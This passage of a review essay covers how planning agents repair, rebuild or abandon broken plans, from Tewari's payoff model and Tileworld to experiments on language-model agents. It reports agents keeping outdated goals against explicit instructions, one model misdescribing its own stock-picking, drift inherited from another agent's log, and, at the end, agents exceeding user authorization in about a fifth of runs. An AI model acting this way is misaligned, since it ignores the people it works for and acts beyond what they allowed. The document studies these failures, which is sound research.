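Creel reached a similar conclusion about reasons by starting from a flaw in the logic. In that logic, an agent cannot have a persistent goal that it believes it has already achieved, so, as Munindar Singh pointed out, it cannot intend to repeat an action it has just completed. In Creel's example, a farmer who raised alfalfa last season wants to raise it again. The proposed remedy is for the agent to intend each action for a specific outcome, here the coming season's yield. Each intended action then has a reason, much as each step does in a validation structure.

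### Three responses to a broken plan

Once an agent knows which parts of its plan have lost their support, it must still decide what to do next. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) compares three responses: *plan repair*, which changes the broken part and keeps the rest; *full replanning*, which builds a new plan for the same goal; and abandoning the goal. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm focused on AI. The paper contains no new experiments with agents, so its value depends on its mathematics. The main proofs follow from the stated assumptions and are short enough to check by hand. A program also tested the basic model in 1.6 million numerical evaluations and found no violations, which supports the algebra but cannot show that the assumptions fit real agents.

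In the model, a plan has n remaining actions, and a disruption makes some of them impossible. The *effective damage depth*, d, is the share of remaining actions that are broken or depend on a broken action, all of which the agent must check again. If 9 of 30 actions are affected, d is 0.3. This measure assumes the worst case, because an agent that finds a perfect substitute for a broken action may not need to change the actions after it.

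The three payoffs are:

Repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × δ_R(d) × n

Full replanning: V − c_P − σ × δ_P × n

Abandonment: W

V is the value of completing the best plan still available, and Δ(d) is how far a repaired plan falls short of that plan. c_R(d) is the cost of working out a repair, and c_P is the cost of working out a new plan. δ_R(d) and δ_P measure how much repairing and replanning change the old plan, per action. σ is the *stability price*, the cost of each unit of change to anyone relying on the old plan. W is the value of the best alternative to continuing, which may be handing the problem to a person.

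The payoff from repairing a plan falls as the depth of damage, d, increases, because repair takes more effort, changes more of the plan and gives a worse result. The payoff from full replanning does not depend on d, so the two payoffs can cross only once, at a threshold d*. The agent should repair the plan when d is below d* and replan when d is above it. If full replanning is worth less than W, the payoff from abandoning the goal, the agent should never replan. It should repair the plan when damage is shallow and abandon the goal when repair is also worth less than W.

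Tewari's baseline has n = 30, V = 40 and c_P = 3. The other terms are δ_P = 0.8, c_R(d) = 6d^1.2, Δ(d) = 8d^1.5 and δ_R(d) = 0.25d. The paper also uses W = 20 and σ = 0.25. With these values, the threshold is about 0.65, so an agent should repair its plan until damage reaches roughly two-thirds of the remaining plan.

### The price of changing a plan

The stability price expresses Bratman's argument from coordination as a number. In the baseline, full replanning changes the plan by 0.8 × 30 = 24 units, which costs other agents 6. If nobody relied on the plan, σ would be 0 and the threshold would fall from 0.65 to about 0.32. If σ were above two-thirds, repair would beat full replanning at every depth. Tewari also gives the exact price at which an agent should keep a repaired plan even though a new one would otherwise be better:

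σ* = (Δ(d) + c_R(d) − c_P) / (n × (δ_P − δ_R(d)))

At d = 0.5 this is about 0.12, because repair is 2.44 worse than full replanning when others' interests are ignored, but it spares others 20.25 units of change.

The number of changed actions is only a rough guide to the harm done to others. In the baseline, a repair at d = 0.3 changes the plan by 2.25 units, and the model's penalty for this is 0.56. Laying mines on the river road could be a change of about that size, and it would block the column's route. In *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014) distinguish similarity between plans from respect for commitments. They represent each commitment as a condition that the new plan should preserve, with a penalty for breaking it. If the vehicles' planner had been given a condition such as "the river road stays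 open", laying the mines would count as breaking a commitment.

As AI systems reduce the resources that planning takes, c_P falls. Tewari proves that when σ is 0, the threshold approaches 0 as c_P does, so the agent builds a new plan after almost every disturbance. Tewari concludes that once replanning takes no resources, the only reason to keep a plan is that other agents rely on it. This holds only if replanning always succeeds. In an appendix, Tewari allows replanning to fail and leave the agent with W. Repairing slight damage can then be better than replanning even when c_P and σ are both 0, because it avoids risking a goal that the agent has nearly reached.

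An agent can also be justified in keeping a plan it would not choose afresh, because revising a plan involves a loss of its own. Tewari shows this with a two-period example. The agent loses θ in each period that it follows a poorly fitting plan and κ if it revises the plan, and a new disturbance arrives before the second period with probability p. The agent should continue if θ × (2 − p) is no more than κ. If κ is 3 and p is 0.5, it should tolerate a loss of up to 2 per period. A higher p raises this limit because a revised plan is less likely to still fit in the second period. An observer therefore cannot diagnose persistence just from seeing an agent continue with an outdated plan.

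Tewari assumes that each repair adds "patch debt", which makes the plan less efficient to run, and shows that the agent should eventually rebuild the plan if this debt grows large enough. A designer could count repairs to notice when many local changes have accumulated. The rebuilt plan would still serve the same goal.

### How damage spreads through a plan

The depth of damage depends on how the actions are connected. If one action breaks at random, the average number that the agent must check again is

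1 + R(G)/n

where G is the plan's dependency graph and R(G) is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through a chain. Tewari calls this the amplification law. In a plan where B depends on A, and C depends on B, there are three such pairs: A–B, B–C and A–C. The average is 1 + 3/3 = 2. Breaking A affects three actions, breaking B affects two and breaking C affects one, which also averages two.

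The effect is large in longer plans. A single chain of 30 actions has 435 dependent pairs, so one break affects 15.5 actions on average. If three vehicles each follow a separate chain of 10 actions, there are only 135 pairs and the average is 5.5. With the baseline threshold of 0.65, a break in any of the first 11 actions of the single chain calls for full replanning. No single break does in the three-chain plan, because it can affect at most 10 actions.

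This is a good reason to divide work into independent parts. It also means that agents will more often repair their own parts without anyone reviewing the whole, which is when substitution can occur.

The calculation also follows dependencies in only one direction, from a broken action to the actions that need its results. When shellfire craters the main road, the column can no longer drive along it, reach the bridge or cross. Even in a graph of the entire operation, the calculation would not count holding the bridge as broken, because the vehicles can still do it, though nobody needs the result. To find such a step, a planner must trace the links backwards from the cancelled crossing to the actions that supported it, as Kambhampati and Hendler's method does when it removes unneeded steps. Nothing in the vehicles' own plan has broken at 03:00, so the depth is 0 and they have no reason to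 stop under Tewari's model.

### Repairing a plan for a dead goal

By 04:00 the vehicles are low on ammunition, and part of their own plan has broken. Tewari does not apply the model to a purpose that has lapsed, but the baseline numbers can be used to work out what would happen. Suppose the vehicles have 30 actions left and must recheck 9 of them, so d = 0.3. At midnight the commander valued holding the bridge at 40. Since the column turned to the ford, the actual value of holding it has been only 10, perhaps as a distraction. The alternative, calling the commander and becoming available for other work, is worth 20.

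The vehicles still use V = 40. For repair, they subtract 1.31 for the poorer plan, 1.41 for working it out and 0.56 for the change to others, which leaves about 36.7. For full replanning, they subtract 3 and 6, which leaves 31. Repair looks best, so they mine the road. With the correct V, every payoff that depends on the goal is 30 lower, and they should abandon the goal.

| Value of holding the bridge | Repair | Full replanning | Abandonment |
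|---|---|---|---|
| V = 40, as at midnight | 36.7 | 31.0 | 20.0 |
| V = 10, after the column turns | 6.7 | 1.0 | 20.0 |

The goal's value, V, does not affect the choice between repair and full replanning. It appears in both payoffs and cancels when the agent compares them, so the threshold is 0.65 whether the goal is worth 40, 10 or nothing. V matters only in the comparison with abandonment, which becomes the best choice in this example when V falls below about 23.3. An agent that can only repair or fully replan therefore cannot abandon a goal that no longer serves a purpose, even if its information is accurate.

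Inspecting the damage more closely would not help the vehicles either. Tewari shows that measuring d is worthwhile only if the result could change the agent's decision. At V = 40, the vehicles will choose either repair or full replanning at any depth, and at V = 10, abandonment is best at every depth. They need to know the value of the goal, which in Tewari's account someone assigns to the agent. The agent cannot read it from its logs or calculate it from its plan. Asking the commander might reveal it, though how practical this is depends on the situation.

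Making full replanning easier does not correct the error in V. Suppose that replanning takes no resources and nobody minds changes to the plan, so c_P and σ are both 0. Vehicles that still use V = 40 now value a new plan at 40 and a repaired one at about 37.3, so they replan. They get the best possible plan for holding the bridge, but holding it is really worth 10, and they give up an alternative worth 20. Their loss is 10, compared with 13.3 when they repaired the old plan under the baseline parameters. Replanning removes the 3.3 they lost through how they pursued the goal, but the remaining 10 comes from pursuing it instead of the alternative.

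Talamadupula and colleagues define replanning in a way that allows goals to change. The planner receives the new state of the world and a set of goals that may differ from the old set, and looks for a plan that fits both. It can then drop the bridge goal as easily as it can choose another firing position, but only if someone has updated the goals.

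## Experiments with planning programs that repair or rebuild plans

Many experiments with planning programs cannot show how often a program keeps working towards a goal that has lost its purpose, because the goal stays worthwhile throughout the test and the score depends only on reaching it. In such a test, the program can never do harm by succeeding, as the vehicles at the bridge did. An experiment can reveal subgoal drift only if a subgoal can lose its value while the program is working on it and the score measures something beyond that subgoal.

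### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

In 1990, Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent avoids obstacles and scores points by filling holes with tiles. Objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter sets, so a hole may vanish while the agent is carrying a tile to it. The total score represents the higher purpose, and filling a hole is a subgoal the agent chooses because it expects to earn points.

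In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991), David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld to compare two kinds of agent. A *bold* agent finishes its current plan before it reconsiders, and a *cautious* agent reconsiders at every opportunity. Kinny and Georgeff varied how fast the world changed relative to the agent's own speed, and measured the share of available points each agent scored. Bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious ones wasted time reviewing plans that were still good. In fast-changing worlds, cautious agents could do better because they noticed when a hole had vanished or a better one had appeared. Agents that kept to their plans but replanned if the target hole disappeared did better than agents that ignored the loss.

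In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a more complex Tileworld. The agent also had to maintain its fuel supply, could stockpile tiles, and earned more for matching a tile's shape to the hole, so it had more to think about. The experiment combined 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change and ran each combination 51 times. The most committed agent outscored the least committed at every rate of change. The difference was statistically significant except at the slowest rate, where scores varied too much for a clear result, and the fastest, where both agents failed at nearly everything.

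The advantage of commitment grew as the world changed faster, peaked, and then shrank. Pollack explains this by two opposing effects. Faster change gives an agent more options and less time to consider them, so it gains more by ignoring most of them. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its possible tasks, so each good opportunity it ignores matters more.

The cautious agents could outperform the bold ones in Kinny and Georgeff's fastest worlds, but they never did in Pollack's. This may be because Pollack's committed agents were less rigid. They used the filter proposed by Bratman, Israel and Pollack, which important-looking options can override.

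A designer who fixes an agent's level of commitment in advance needs to know how fast the world will change. In *Principles of Intention Reconsideration*, Schut and Wooldridge instead let the agent decide as it goes. Before each action, the agent estimates whether reconsidering would be worth more than carrying out the next step of its plan, and reconsiders only if so. It outperformed agents with fixed policies in Tileworld, but it received the statistics of how its world changed, which Schut and Wooldridge acknowledge is a demanding assumption. In the bridge example, the vehicles would need to know how often commanders divert columns.

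Tileworld scores can reflect persistence with a subgoal that can no longer be achieved. An agent that carries a tile to a vanished hole scores lower because it loses time it could have spent earning points elsewhere. But spending too long thinking also lowers the score, so these experiments show which policy scores highest overall and do not measure how often agents pursued unachievable subgoals.

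The agent is also in an easier position than the vehicles. It chose the hole itself, knows that holes are worth points, and can observe the grid. If it doesn't notice that the hole has disappeared, it still finds out on arrival, when it has nothing to fill. The vehicles can successfully hold the bridge until 06:00 without learning that anything has changed.

### How much of the old plan survives

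In *Plan stability*, Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006) studied how an agent should change a plan that it can no longer use, whereas the Tileworld experiments tested when an agent should reconsider. They compared full replanning with their own repair program, built on an existing planner called LPG. Their main measure was plan stability, which is how much of the old plan remains in the new one.

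Repair preserved more of the old plan than full replanning did and found new plans faster. Tewari cites figures from one test domain, DriverLog-Time, in which drivers and trucks deliver packages. Repair changed 8.9 per cent of the original plan's first-step actions, compared with 66.0 per cent for full replanning. Full replanning kept as little as 15 to 20 per cent of an original plan, and repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem.

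The gain in speed was found on the problems tested and does not hold for every problem. Bernhard Nebel and Jana Koehler proved in 1995 that, in the worst case, reusing an old plan takes no less computation than making a new one. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) still takes the 2006 result as its starting point. It gives military operations and warehouse automation as examples of settings where outside events or other agents' actions can make a plan fail.

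More recent measurements suggest that the benefit of starting from the old plan depends on what has changed. *When Local Guarantees Do Not Compose* (2026) tested trip-planning programs. After an attraction closed, replanning from the old plan kept 81 per cent of the itinerary, against 35 per cent for replanning from scratch. After a budget cut, or when more people joined the trip, the two methods produced identical plans, because these changes reopened every decision that depended on money. In another test, programs that favoured the old plan kept 68.0 per cent of it and lost 0.021 in quality, while programs that started from scratch kept 66.8 per cent and lost 0.011.

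In both studies the goal may change partway through. Fox and colleagues explicitly allow for new goals as well as a new world state, and a smaller budget or a larger party changes the traveller's request. But the experimenter tells the program about the change, so the experiments leave out the step at which the vehicles went wrong.

Plan stability would also be a misleading score for the vehicles. They would score perfectly if they stayed at the bridge until 06:00, but poorly if they left to cover the ford, because they would discard most of their plan. A high score shows only that the vehicles kept their plan, so it is a good result only if the experimenter has first checked that the plan is still worth keeping.

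### Travel plans after cancellations

*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways to revise a trip when a flight, hotel or attraction becomes unavailable after the traveller has accepted the itinerary.

In full replanning, a language model extracts the requirements from the traveller's request, and a constraint solver then builds a new itinerary without trying to keep the old one. Hierarchical repair, which uses no language model, arranges the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks, finds the action that fails, and replaces the part of the tree containing it. If that doesn't work, it moves up to a larger task and tries again. In local editing, a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items and leaves the rest unchanged.

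The researchers tested 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. The table gives the results for hierarchical repair and for the other two strategies when they used Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The share of the itinerary kept is calculated only from successful repairs.

| Strategy | Success, one disruption | Itinerary kept | Success, several disruptions | Itinerary kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
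| Full replanning | 97.0% | 65% | 93.0% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 93% | 89.0% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 93% | 67.0% | 86% |

With one disruption, full replanning and hierarchical repair differed in success by only one case in 500, but replanning made about 6.6 changes to the itinerary while repair made one. With several disruptions, full replanning succeeded more often. This resembles the threshold in Tewari's model, above which an agent should stop repairing and build a new plan. In the 167 cases with several disruptions that both methods solved, replanning made 9.1 changes on average and hierarchical repair made 2.2.

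Full replanning's lead depended on which language model read the request, though. With several disruptions, it succeeded in 85.5 per cent of cases with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 84.0 per cent with Qwen 3.8 Flash, both below hierarchical repair's 89.0 per cent. Since the solver did the rest of the work, the difference probably came from how reliably each model extracted the traveller's requirements. Even with Gemini, full replanning led by only eight cases out of 200, and hierarchical repair reached its five-minute time limit in twelve.

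In 125 of the single-disruption cases, no valid itinerary existed because a hotel that the traveller required was unavailable, and the correct response was to report this. Full replanning with Gemini and hierarchical repair both reported it every time, but full replanning with DeepSeek reported it in only 85 cases and local editing with Qwen in 60. These cases test whether a system drops a goal that has become impossible, which is one of Cohen and Levesque's grounds for dropping a goal. No case tests whether a system drops a goal when the reason for it has gone, which is the ground that matters at the bridge.

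The study cannot reveal subgoal drift at the level of the trip, because the traveller's request does not change in any of the 700 cases. Suppose the traveller was flying to a conference and the organisers cancelled it. The flights and hotel would still be available, and the itinerary would still meet every stated requirement. If the airline then cancelled the outbound flight, a program that found another flight would count as successful, with most of the itinerary intact.

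Hierarchical repair offers limited protection against subgoal drift because it moves from a failed action to the task that action serves only when repair at the lower level fails. Once it finds a replacement flight, it stops without examining the purpose of the trip. The vehicles' decision to mine the river road was also a successful repair, so it would have ended the search at the lowest level.

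### Similar plans that break commitments

Fox and colleagues valued stability partly because other agents rely on the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues tested whether keeping the new plan similar to the old one protects those agents. They generated 48 problems in a simulated warehouse, where forklifts and transports bring packages from shelves to packing stations. Packages fall off at random, and vehicles break down and need a tow truck. The same planning program had to recover in three ways: by finding any workable plan, by keeping as many of the old actions as possible, or by keeping as many commitments as possible. A commitment was a condition in the old plan that involved another agent, such as a particular transport carrying a particular package.

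Each way of replanning did best by its own measure. Searching for any workable plan was orders of magnitude faster, and the program that aimed for similarity kept the most actions. But that program also generally broke the most commitments, even more than the program that ignored the old plan. Talamadupula and colleagues suggest that the few actions it changes may be the ones that others were relying on, and that an action it keeps may no longer have the same result because the world has changed.

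This can happen in a slightly changed version of the bridge example. Suppose the vehicles have a plan of 30 actions, one of which is to signal to the column that the bridge is safe. A revised plan that drops only the signal keeps 29 of the 30 actions, or about 97 per cent, but the column never crosses because its commander is waiting for the signal.

The goal in every warehouse problem was to pack all the packages, and this remained worth doing throughout, so persistence could not appear. Substitution could appear to a limited extent. A program may pack everything and still leave a tow-truck crew or a forklift driver with a useless plan, and the count of broken commitments measures that harm separately from whether the goal was met.

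That count also has a weakness, because the researchers derived the commitments automatically from the old plan and gave each the same penalty, whether or not another agent still needed it. If the vehicles' presence at the bridge were a commitment to the column, leaving at 03:00 would count as breaking it, even though the column no longer needed them there. An agent that protects every old commitment can therefore keep commitments to people who have since changed their plans.

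### Repair in teams that can barely communicate

A team that replans together has to exchange messages, which for some teams is harder than the planning itself. Komenda, Novák and Pěchouček (2012), in *Decentralized Multi-agent Plan Repair in Dynamic Environments*, give the example of underwater vehicles, which may carry powerful computers but can communicate only by slow, resource-intensive acoustic signals. They predicted that a team that has to coordinate closely would need less communication to repair a plan than to replan from scratch. Their experiments with three repair methods they built confirmed this.

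Less communication is an advantage only while the team's goal remains valid, as it did throughout this study. The definitions of failure also don't cover what happened at the bridge. A *weak failure* occurs when an action does not have its expected effect, and a *strong failure* when the next action cannot start. Neither has occurred at 03:00, because the vehicles' own plan is still working. If the vehicles contact others only when their own plan fails, they will have no occasion to hear about the ford.

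The planning method behind this work distinguishes between public and private actions, which could prevent some substitution. An action is *public* if its preconditions or effects involve facts that also matter to another agent's actions, and *private* otherwise. Agents may plan private actions alone but must coordinate public ones. Moving to a better firing position would usually be private. Mining the river road would be public, because the column can use the road only while it is clear. The vehicles would then have to check with the column before laying mines, but only if their model of the operation included the column's new route. If they were using a model from midnight, which would list the main road instead, they could wrongly classify the mining as private.

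### Virtual commanders and agents that change their goals

Unlike the warehouse and travel studies, military simulations include a chain of command. Randall Hill, Jonathan Gratch and Paul Rosenbloom (2000), in *Flexible Group Behavior*, described virtual commanders that plan missions on simulated battlefields, monitor them and replan when necessary. Each commander can also take different stances towards others, such as collaborating with friendly units, giving orders to subordinates, deferring to superiors and trying to frustrate the enemy. A commander that defers to a superior changes its own plan only within the limits of the superior's plan, which should make some harmful substitutions less likely.

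Hill and colleagues present their work on virtual commanders as lessons learned from building the system. They show that a program can plan at several levels of command, but they do not measure how often a subordinate's revision helped or harmed the superior's purpose. To measure this, an experimenter would have to change the superior's purpose during a mission, tell only some subordinates, and score the result for the whole force.

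*Goal reasoning* lets an agent change its goals as well as its plans. David Aha and colleagues at the US Naval Research Laboratory developed an influential version. *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (2010), by Matthew Molineaux, Matthew Klenk and Aha, describes an agent called ARTUE. It compares what it observes with what its plan led it to expect, tries to explain any discrepancy, forms new goals in response, and then decides which goals to pursue now.

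At the bridge, such an agent might expect to see the column on the main road by 05:00. If the road stayed empty, it could infer that the column had taken another route, form the goal of finding and covering it, and rank this above holding the bridge. It would still lose two hours, because the column turned at 03:00. An agent whose plan mentioned only the bridge would not expect to see the column, so it would not recognize the empty road as a sign that something had changed.

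The researchers tested ARTUE in a Navy training simulation, in scenarios where unexpected events called for new goals. They found that each component contributed to its performance, including those that form and manage goals. This test avoids the problem with the travel and warehouse studies, because the agent's first goal may stop being the right one and nobody gives it a replacement. It is therefore closer to the bridge than Tileworld is. In Tileworld, one hole may replace another, but the general task of filling holes stays worthwhile.

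Letting a program change its goals also creates a new way for substitution to happen. ARTUE forms goals from rules that its designers wrote in advance, and the same team chose the test scenarios, so good results in those scenarios do not show how it would behave when no rule fits. A rule to conserve ammunition when it runs low is sensible in most fights, but at 04:00 it would lead the vehicles to mine the river road.

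## Language-model agents in experiments and in use

A language-model agent consists of a language model and tools, such as a web browser or a trading account. It takes instructions in ordinary language and needs no hand-written rules for forming goals. The instructions can explain what a subgoal is for and when to drop it. Experimenters can therefore give an agent what the vehicles at the bridge lacked, a reason for the subgoal, and test whether it stops pursuing the subgoal in time.

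### A profit goal that serves an emissions goal

In 2025, Arike and colleagues came close to a direct test of subgoal drift. They put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund whose lasting goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. As a subgoal, the agent first had to maximise profit until the fund managed $5 billion, because a fund of that size could take part in large environmental investments.

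Once the fund reached $5 billion, the agent no longer had a reason to pursue profit. Under its instructions, it had to immediately start ignoring profit, put all new money into low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission stocks it already held. The agent received no message when the fund passed the threshold, so it had to look up the fund's size each quarter and notice the change itself.

The researchers fixed the quarter of the switch in advance, whatever the agent bought or sold. They also made sure that over 95 per cent of the portfolio was then in stocks suited to the profit goal, so that the agent had investments to undo. The profit phase lasted between 2 and 64 quarters, and the researchers measured the agent's behaviour over the next 10. In half the tests, the emails and news articles during those 10 quarters favoured profit, and included a complaint from a pension fund about its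 returns.

Two scores measure drift by comparing each run with a baseline in which the same model pursues low emissions from the start. The action score covers new purchases. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its available money into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent in the test, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. The inaction score covers what the agent fails to sell, and is the share of high-emission stocks in the final portfolio minus the share in the baseline. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent that does better than its baseline scores 0.

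Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 runs for each condition. Drift grew with the length of the profit phase, but the amount varied widely between models. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters, even without emails and articles pushing it towards profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an action score of 0 in all 240 runs and drifted only slightly, through inaction, in the hardest conditions.

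Inaction scores were consistently higher than action scores. Without outside pressure, Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks after the switch, but it kept more of the old stocks the longer the profit phase had lasted. Vehicles that behaved this way would send patrols to the ford when ordered but leave most of their force at the bridge.

This is persistence, but unlike in the bridge example, ignorance doesn't explain it. The agents had the reason for the subgoal, the condition that ended it and an explicit instruction to sell, and they could look up the fund's size at any time. Some of them could restate all this. Questioned at the end of one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku described both phases correctly but then reported that it was choosing stocks "based solely on growth potential and financial returns". Asked the same question in another run, GPT-4o noticed that it still held high-emission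 stocks and identified two to sell.

### What a stronger prompt can do

Arike and colleagues also ran simpler tests in which the agent had one goal throughout but received emails and articles promoting another. When the instructions only stated the goal, final action scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions, and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make a profit. The researchers then added a reminder that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and an order to ignore the other completely. Drift fell significantly for every model and both goals.

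The tests with a temporary profit phase already used this stronger wording, and most of the agents drifted anyway. Emphasis seems to help an agent that only has to keep doing what it has been doing, but in these tests the agent had to do the opposite once the fund reached $5 billion.

### Why the agents kept to the old goal

At each step, a language model reads a record of its instructions and everything it has done since. Arike and colleagues tested whether the instructions lose their influence as they move further back in this record. They replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one fragment of text. Drift was much lower than in the original tests, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction score, so distance alone explains little of the original drift.

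The agent may also drift because it copies its own earlier behaviour. After a long profit phase, the record contains dozens of examples of buying for profit. To test this, the researchers replaced the agent's side of the record with meaningless strings and checked whether it would go on producing nonsense. Drift scores rose with the number of nonsense examples, and they concluded that copying was the main cause of the drift.

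The evidence for that conclusion is weak. For each model that drifted, the researchers calculated how closely its scores in this test followed its original scores, across only five lengths of profit phase. The six correlations range from 0.16 to 0.89. With five points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and only one does. In addition, an agent that copies nonsense cannot use its trading tools, so it gets a high drift score without pursuing profit.

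Another of their tests gives firmer support to the broader claim that something in the agent's history, rather than a more complicated portfolio, caused the increase in drift. When the researchers erased the record at the end of the profit phase but left the portfolio and instructions in place, longer profit phases no longer produced more drift. The test does not show whether copying or some other effect of the history was responsible.

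The researchers also asked whether some models restate the lasting goal as a reminder while pursuing the temporary one. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's record of the profit phase than when it continued from its own. Sonnet invested in the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's record. However, most of the individual differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap between the two models remained with either record.

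Later work supports a role for fresh reasoning. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) gave agents a small task of moving files while other events locked and unlocked the files. When an event made an earlier note wrong, agents that reasoned at each step acted on the new event, while agents that did not reason before acting responded little to it. An agent with an outdated subgoal may therefore need to reason again rather than rely on a record of its past reasoning.

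### Newer models and inherited drift

All four models in the 2025 study date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the trading simulation between December 2025 and February 2026 with GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and kept GPT-4o mini for comparison. It tested the Gemini and Claude models with and without extended reasoning. Most conditions had ten runs.

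The newer models showed almost no drift when given a profit goal and 30 quarters of messages urging them to cut emissions, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model take over the fund after GPT-4o mini had been drifting for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard Gemini model continued in the same direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually named the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it.

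The study repeated the temporary-goal test with the two goals swapped. The agent had to cut emissions until the fund's total fell below 100 million tonnes a quarter, and then maximise profit. Unlike GPT-4o mini, the newer models consistently recognised when the temporary phase had ended. Most drifted little afterwards, but Qwen3-235B and both versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trouble acting on the change even though they recognised it.

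In one run with Qwen3-235B, three quarters after a 32-quarter emissions phase ended, the agent correctly stated that profit was now its only objective and called two of its old holdings "prime candidates for sale". It kept them because it had no "explicit sell orders", even though its instructions required it to put its whole budget, including earlier investments, into the stocks that suited the current phase. The agent had updated its goal without undoing the decisions that depended on the old one. A planner with a validation structure would have linked those holdings to the emissions goal and marked them as no longer needed.

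Drift was worse when newer models took over from GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini ran the 32-quarter emissions phase and continued for another 10 quarters, and a newer model then had 10 quarters to correct the drift. Only GPT-5.1 consistently brought its drift to zero. The others generally invested new money correctly but kept the old environmental stocks. When the emissions phase lasted 16 quarters, Gemini with extended reasoning also recovered fully.

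Some of this drift may reflect unclear instructions. The researchers compared prompts with and without a sentence telling the agent to reallocate its existing investments too. Adding the sentence made GPT-5-mini, which had pursued the goal imperfectly without it, consistently reliable. It made little difference to the other models, and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash drifted marginally more with it.

How well a model followed instructions in general was not a good predictor of inherited drift either. When a user's message contradicted the goal in the agent's main instructions, Qwen3-235B followed the main instructions more often than any model except the two from OpenAI, yet it was among the most prone to inherit drift. Gemini usually followed the user's message, but it reliably switched to the new goal when the researchers rewrote the main instructions partway through a run. In that second test,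 Qwen3-235B and standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal.

Whether agents inherited drift also depended on the task. In a simulated emergency department, where agents put a queue of patients in order, most of the newer models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini. The choices there were simpler and each condition had only five runs, so it is hard to tell why the results differed. The trading results still suggest a risk for any task that passes from one agent to another, because the new agent may read a log of sensible defensive decisions and continue the pattern.

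### Requests that change midway

In the trading simulation, the instructions set out the change of goal in advance. Several experiments from 2026 instead have a user change the request while the agent is working. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models this way on long web-browsing tasks, where earlier actions had already altered the websites. The user might add to the request, revise it or withdraw part of it. The agents generally did better with the updates than without them, but they often kept relying on assumptions that the user had since overturned, or gave answers that did not fit the new goal.

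Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, isolated the effect of outdated requests. They converted tasks with checkable answers into conversations in which the user changes course before arriving at the original request. Across eight models, agents produced fewer fully correct solutions when they had to recover the request from the conversation than when they received it in a single message. In one set of 627 cases, the average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as the amount of superseded and withdrawn information in the conversations increased. Keeping an explicit list of the requirements still in force raised the average score on another test from 0.367 to 0.467, but most of the difficulty remained.

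In these experiments the user announces the change, so the agent doesn't have to discover it. *DynaRev* (2026) adds conditional changes, such as a request to book a different hotel if the first one has no parking. The agent must then inspect the website to find out which request applies, much as an agent with Cohen and Levesque's third clause must find out whether the reason for its goal still holds. Agents in this benchmark often met only part of the final requirements, and their results varied with the model and the type of change.

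The usual design of web agents does little to help them notice when a subgoal is no longer needed. In the design that *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) examines, a language model checks after each subgoal whether the agent has achieved it. If not, the agent either continues planning from its last successful subgoal or discards the plan and writes a new one. The design includes no check of whether the subgoal is still needed.

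### Giving up a goal that is no longer the best

An agent may also need to drop a goal when a better one becomes available, even if the request hasn't changed. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) tested this with a game that psychologists had developed for people. The player fills a net with one type of animal to earn a point. The number of each animal on offer changes every turn, sometimes sharply, so switching animals can be worthwhile even though the player loses what is already in the net. People tend to stay with their first choice for too long. The models varied, and most differed from the human average. Qwen3 32B persisted about as much as people did but filled fewer nets, possibly because it chose badly when it did switch.

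*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) found no such tendency in another model, gpt-oss-120B. The study used written scenarios about whether to continue a failing project, with and without a sentence about money already spent. That sentence makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue. For the model, the difference was at most 1.9 points in each of twelve versions, each with 160 responses.

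The different tasks may explain the different results. In the written scenarios, the model is told that continuing has poor prospects and that stopping would be more cost-effective, so it only has to accept what it reads. In the game, the player must work out from changing offers that the current goal is no longer worth pursuing. Subgoal drift usually involves working this out too, so good results in the written scenarios are only limited evidence that an agent will avoid drift.

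### Exceeding authority

Several recent studies measure a related failure, in which agents do things their users never authorised. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of this behaviour. They ran each task with every combination of four models, two levels of reasoning effort and three agent frameworks, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for one configuration of GPT-5.6 Sol to 26.6 per cent for one configuration of GLM 5.3.

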